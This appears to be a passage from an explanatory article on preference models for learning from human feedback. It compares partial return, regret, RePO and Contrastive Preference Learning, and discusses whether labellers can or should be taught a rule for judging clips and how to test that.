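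More recent preference models make other assumptions about what labellers expect. *SP3O* argues against regret because people may not know the best way to do a task, and assumes only that they can roughly estimate how well the agent on the screen would do if it carried on as it is. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes RePO, a method for judging steps in a language model's reasoning. RePO compares the best result still possible before a step with the result expected if the model that wrote the step continues in its own way.

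| Preference model | The future that labellers have in mind |
|---|---|
| Partial return | None |
| Regret | The best possible behaviour |
| Bootstrapped return | Whatever they believe will happen, true or false |
| SP3O | The agent on the screen carrying on as it is, roughly estimated |
| RePO | The best possible behaviour, compared with the agent's own |

The argument for RePO relies on psychological research showing that people imagine outcomes and alternatives when they judge a decision. RePO's gains on maths benchmarks and preference datasets show that the training method is useful, but not that it correctly describes how people judge decisions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) still treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models.

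Each row of the table may be right for some labellers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this as one argument for changing people, since even a good model's predictions won't fully match individuals who judge in their own ways. A developer could fit a separate model to each person, but 50 labels are far too few if a flexible model needs thousands. Teaching everyone to use the same rule could take less work than finding out which rule each person uses.

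Their other argument applies even if someone finds a perfect description of how people judge. A different model might still need fewer labels, have better guarantees or allow a simpler algorithm, so it could be worth asking people to follow that model.

### An algorithm worth conforming to

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) is a good example. It introduces a method for the regret model that learns the policy directly, without learning a reward function. Learning a reward function under regret takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to work out the best possible behaviour again each time it updates its reward estimate.

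It relies on a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions. The best policy then doesn't always take the best action, but takes better actions more often. In this version, the optimal advantage of an action, which measures how far it falls short, is

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the optimal policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed, so the algorithm can put the policy's own probabilities into the preference model:

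$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \,-\, \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)}}$$

Suppose that at a fork the policy takes the long road 80% of the time, the shortcut 10% and turns back 10%. With $\alpha = 1$ and clips of a single move, the formula predicts that people prefer the long road to the shortcut with probability $0.8/(0.8 + 0.1)$, or 89%. If most labellers choose the shortcut, training makes the policy take it more often, and the combined probability of the other two moves falls because all three must add up to 1. This requirement also removes the unknown constant that caused trouble for partial return, since adding a constant to every advantage would change the sum.

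The method finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited labels from people who follow regret, apart from the random errors that the formula allows. In tests on simulated robot arms, it took 10.2 hours, while a method that first learned a reward function took 16.5. With sparse comparisons and direct measurements from the simulator, it outperformed earlier methods on five of six tasks. When the robots learned from images, it and the reward-learning method performed about equally well. Direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models, is the special case of this method in which each segment is one move from the same state.

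A program that calculated regret produced the labels in those tests, so they fit the regret model by design. Hejna and colleagues also used the human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected for hopping and walking tasks. The data for these tasks came either from a partly trained robot's practice or from a mixture of expert and weaker behaviour.

| Task and data | Reward learned first, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
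|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, with expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, practice data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walking, with expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, practice data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

Hejna and colleagues suggest that the poor result in the last row may have come from labels that didn't follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. This would support teaching labellers the regret rule, but the method did well on hopping, where the written rules were almost the same. The method also learned from human labels only through a model that imitated them and labelled more pairs, and errors in this step could have caused the low score.

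In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, an agent is in a good state, where staying carries a small penalty and leaving carries none. Leaving takes it to a bad state, where every action carries a large penalty. Someone who judges single moves by partial return will prefer leaving. An algorithm that assumes regret infers that leaving is the best move and trains the agent to do it.

A developer should therefore choose a rule that people can follow. Regret suits tasks where labellers know what good play looks like. If they can recognise a good result but not the best way to reach it, teaching them regret may only make them apply false beliefs more consistently, and partial return would be safer.

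### Whether the wants stay the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assigned the rewards in their games, so their experiments show only that people can apply one list of points in different ways. They don't test whether the same instruction would change someone's own values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often work out a preference only when asked. When they do, the rule in the instruction may influence the preference they form.

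Labels alone can't settle this, because people who turn against lottery tickets after a lesson in regret may have either learned to judge decisions or come to dislike gambling. To tell these apart, a developer would need to measure people's values without showing them clips. For example, passengers could say how many minutes of delay they would accept for a smoother ride, before and after a lesson about judging driving. If their answers changed more than those of passengers who had no lesson, the lesson probably changed what they want. It would be worth asking again a few weeks later to see whether the change lasted, since people who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept up their new behaviour.

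Nobody can calculate conformity for values people already held, because the calculation requires knowing their true rewards. Checking how well the model predicts new labels doesn't solve this problem, because an algorithm that has wrongly inferred a dislike of coins from labels favouring direct driving will still predict more such labels correctly.

Some departures from regret are still visible. If two vans make the same move from the same cell and differ only in luck, their regret is equal whatever the labeller values, so labellers who keep choosing the lucky van are not following regret.

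A more useful measure is how people rate the final behaviour. A developer could train one agent on labels from people who had the lesson and another on labels from people who didn't, then ask new people which agent they prefer, without saying which is which. Kim and colleagues compared preference models in a similar way. They watched anonymized pairs of robots 40 times per comparison and preferred those trained with Preference Transformer. But they had also written the rules and given the labels, so they were likely to favour robots that followed their own rules. If people prefer one agent 65% of the time, 40 independent judgments would detect that preference less than half the time, and about 85 would be needed for an 80% chance. The raters should see whole trips, since with short clips it would again be unclear whether they were judging by partial return or regret.

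### Following a rule one rejects

A labeller who disagrees with a rule may misunderstand what the label is for. People who learned the partial return rule in the delivery game agreed with it only about half the time, perhaps because it made them choose a van that took a needless detour for a coin. But an algorithm that assumes partial return uses this label only to learn that coins are worth something. It works out the best route later, from all the rewards together, and that route can still go straight to the destination. If a developer explained this to labellers, they might mind the rule less.

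The objection is more serious when the rule leaves out something that people value. For example, a robot that helps an elderly man dress might do up his buttons quickly in one clip and wait while he does them himself in another. A labeller who must choose the clip with "better immediate outcomes" may pick the first, even if they care more about the man's independence than about speed. If the developer hasn't thought of independence, they won't learn from the labels that the rule omits it.

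To catch such cases, designers could occasionally ask labellers on screen which clip they would choose without the rule. Disagreements about detours would suggest that the rule is working as intended, while disagreements about buttons would suggest that a value is missing. These disagreements should carry most weight if the labellers have authority, in the sense Coyne describes, to decide how the robot should behave, because a rule that overrides their judgement would then defeat the purpose of asking them.

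### Outcomes and decisions in separate datasets

A developer doesn't have to choose a single rule, and could follow Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' suggestion of collecting both partial-return labels, which record good outcomes, and regret labels, which record good decisions. The algorithm could learn one reward function from both by adding the two losses:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = \text{loss}_{\text{partial return}}(\hat r, D_{\text{outcomes}}) + \text{loss}_{\text{regret}}(\hat r, D_{\text{decisions}})$$

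In the earlier coin example, each dataset gives one limit on the value of a coin. Let $c$ be the reward for a coin and $k$ the penalty for a move. Someone who judges outcomes prefers the van that fetches the coin, which is evidence that $c > 0$. Someone who judges decisions prefers the van that drives straight to the goal, which is evidence that $c < 4k$. Together, the labels put the value of a coin between 0 and the penalty for four moves.

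The developer has to tell the algorithm which rule produced each label. If the developer mixed equal numbers of both answers and assumed partial return for every label, the best fit for this pair would be $c = 0$, as if coins were worthless. Assuming regret for every label would give $c = 4k$, as if people couldn't decide whether the detour was worthwhile.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and it would raise practical questions. If different people provide the two datasets, they may also value different things. If the same people provide both, learning the first rule may affect how they apply the second. With a fixed budget, each dataset can be only half as large.

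Combining the datasets also assumes that people want the same things under both rules. A developer can partly check this by learning a separate reward function from each dataset before combining them. If the outcome labels imply that coins are worthless while the decision labels favour long detours to collect them, one group isn't following its rule, the groups value different things, or the instructions have changed what people want.
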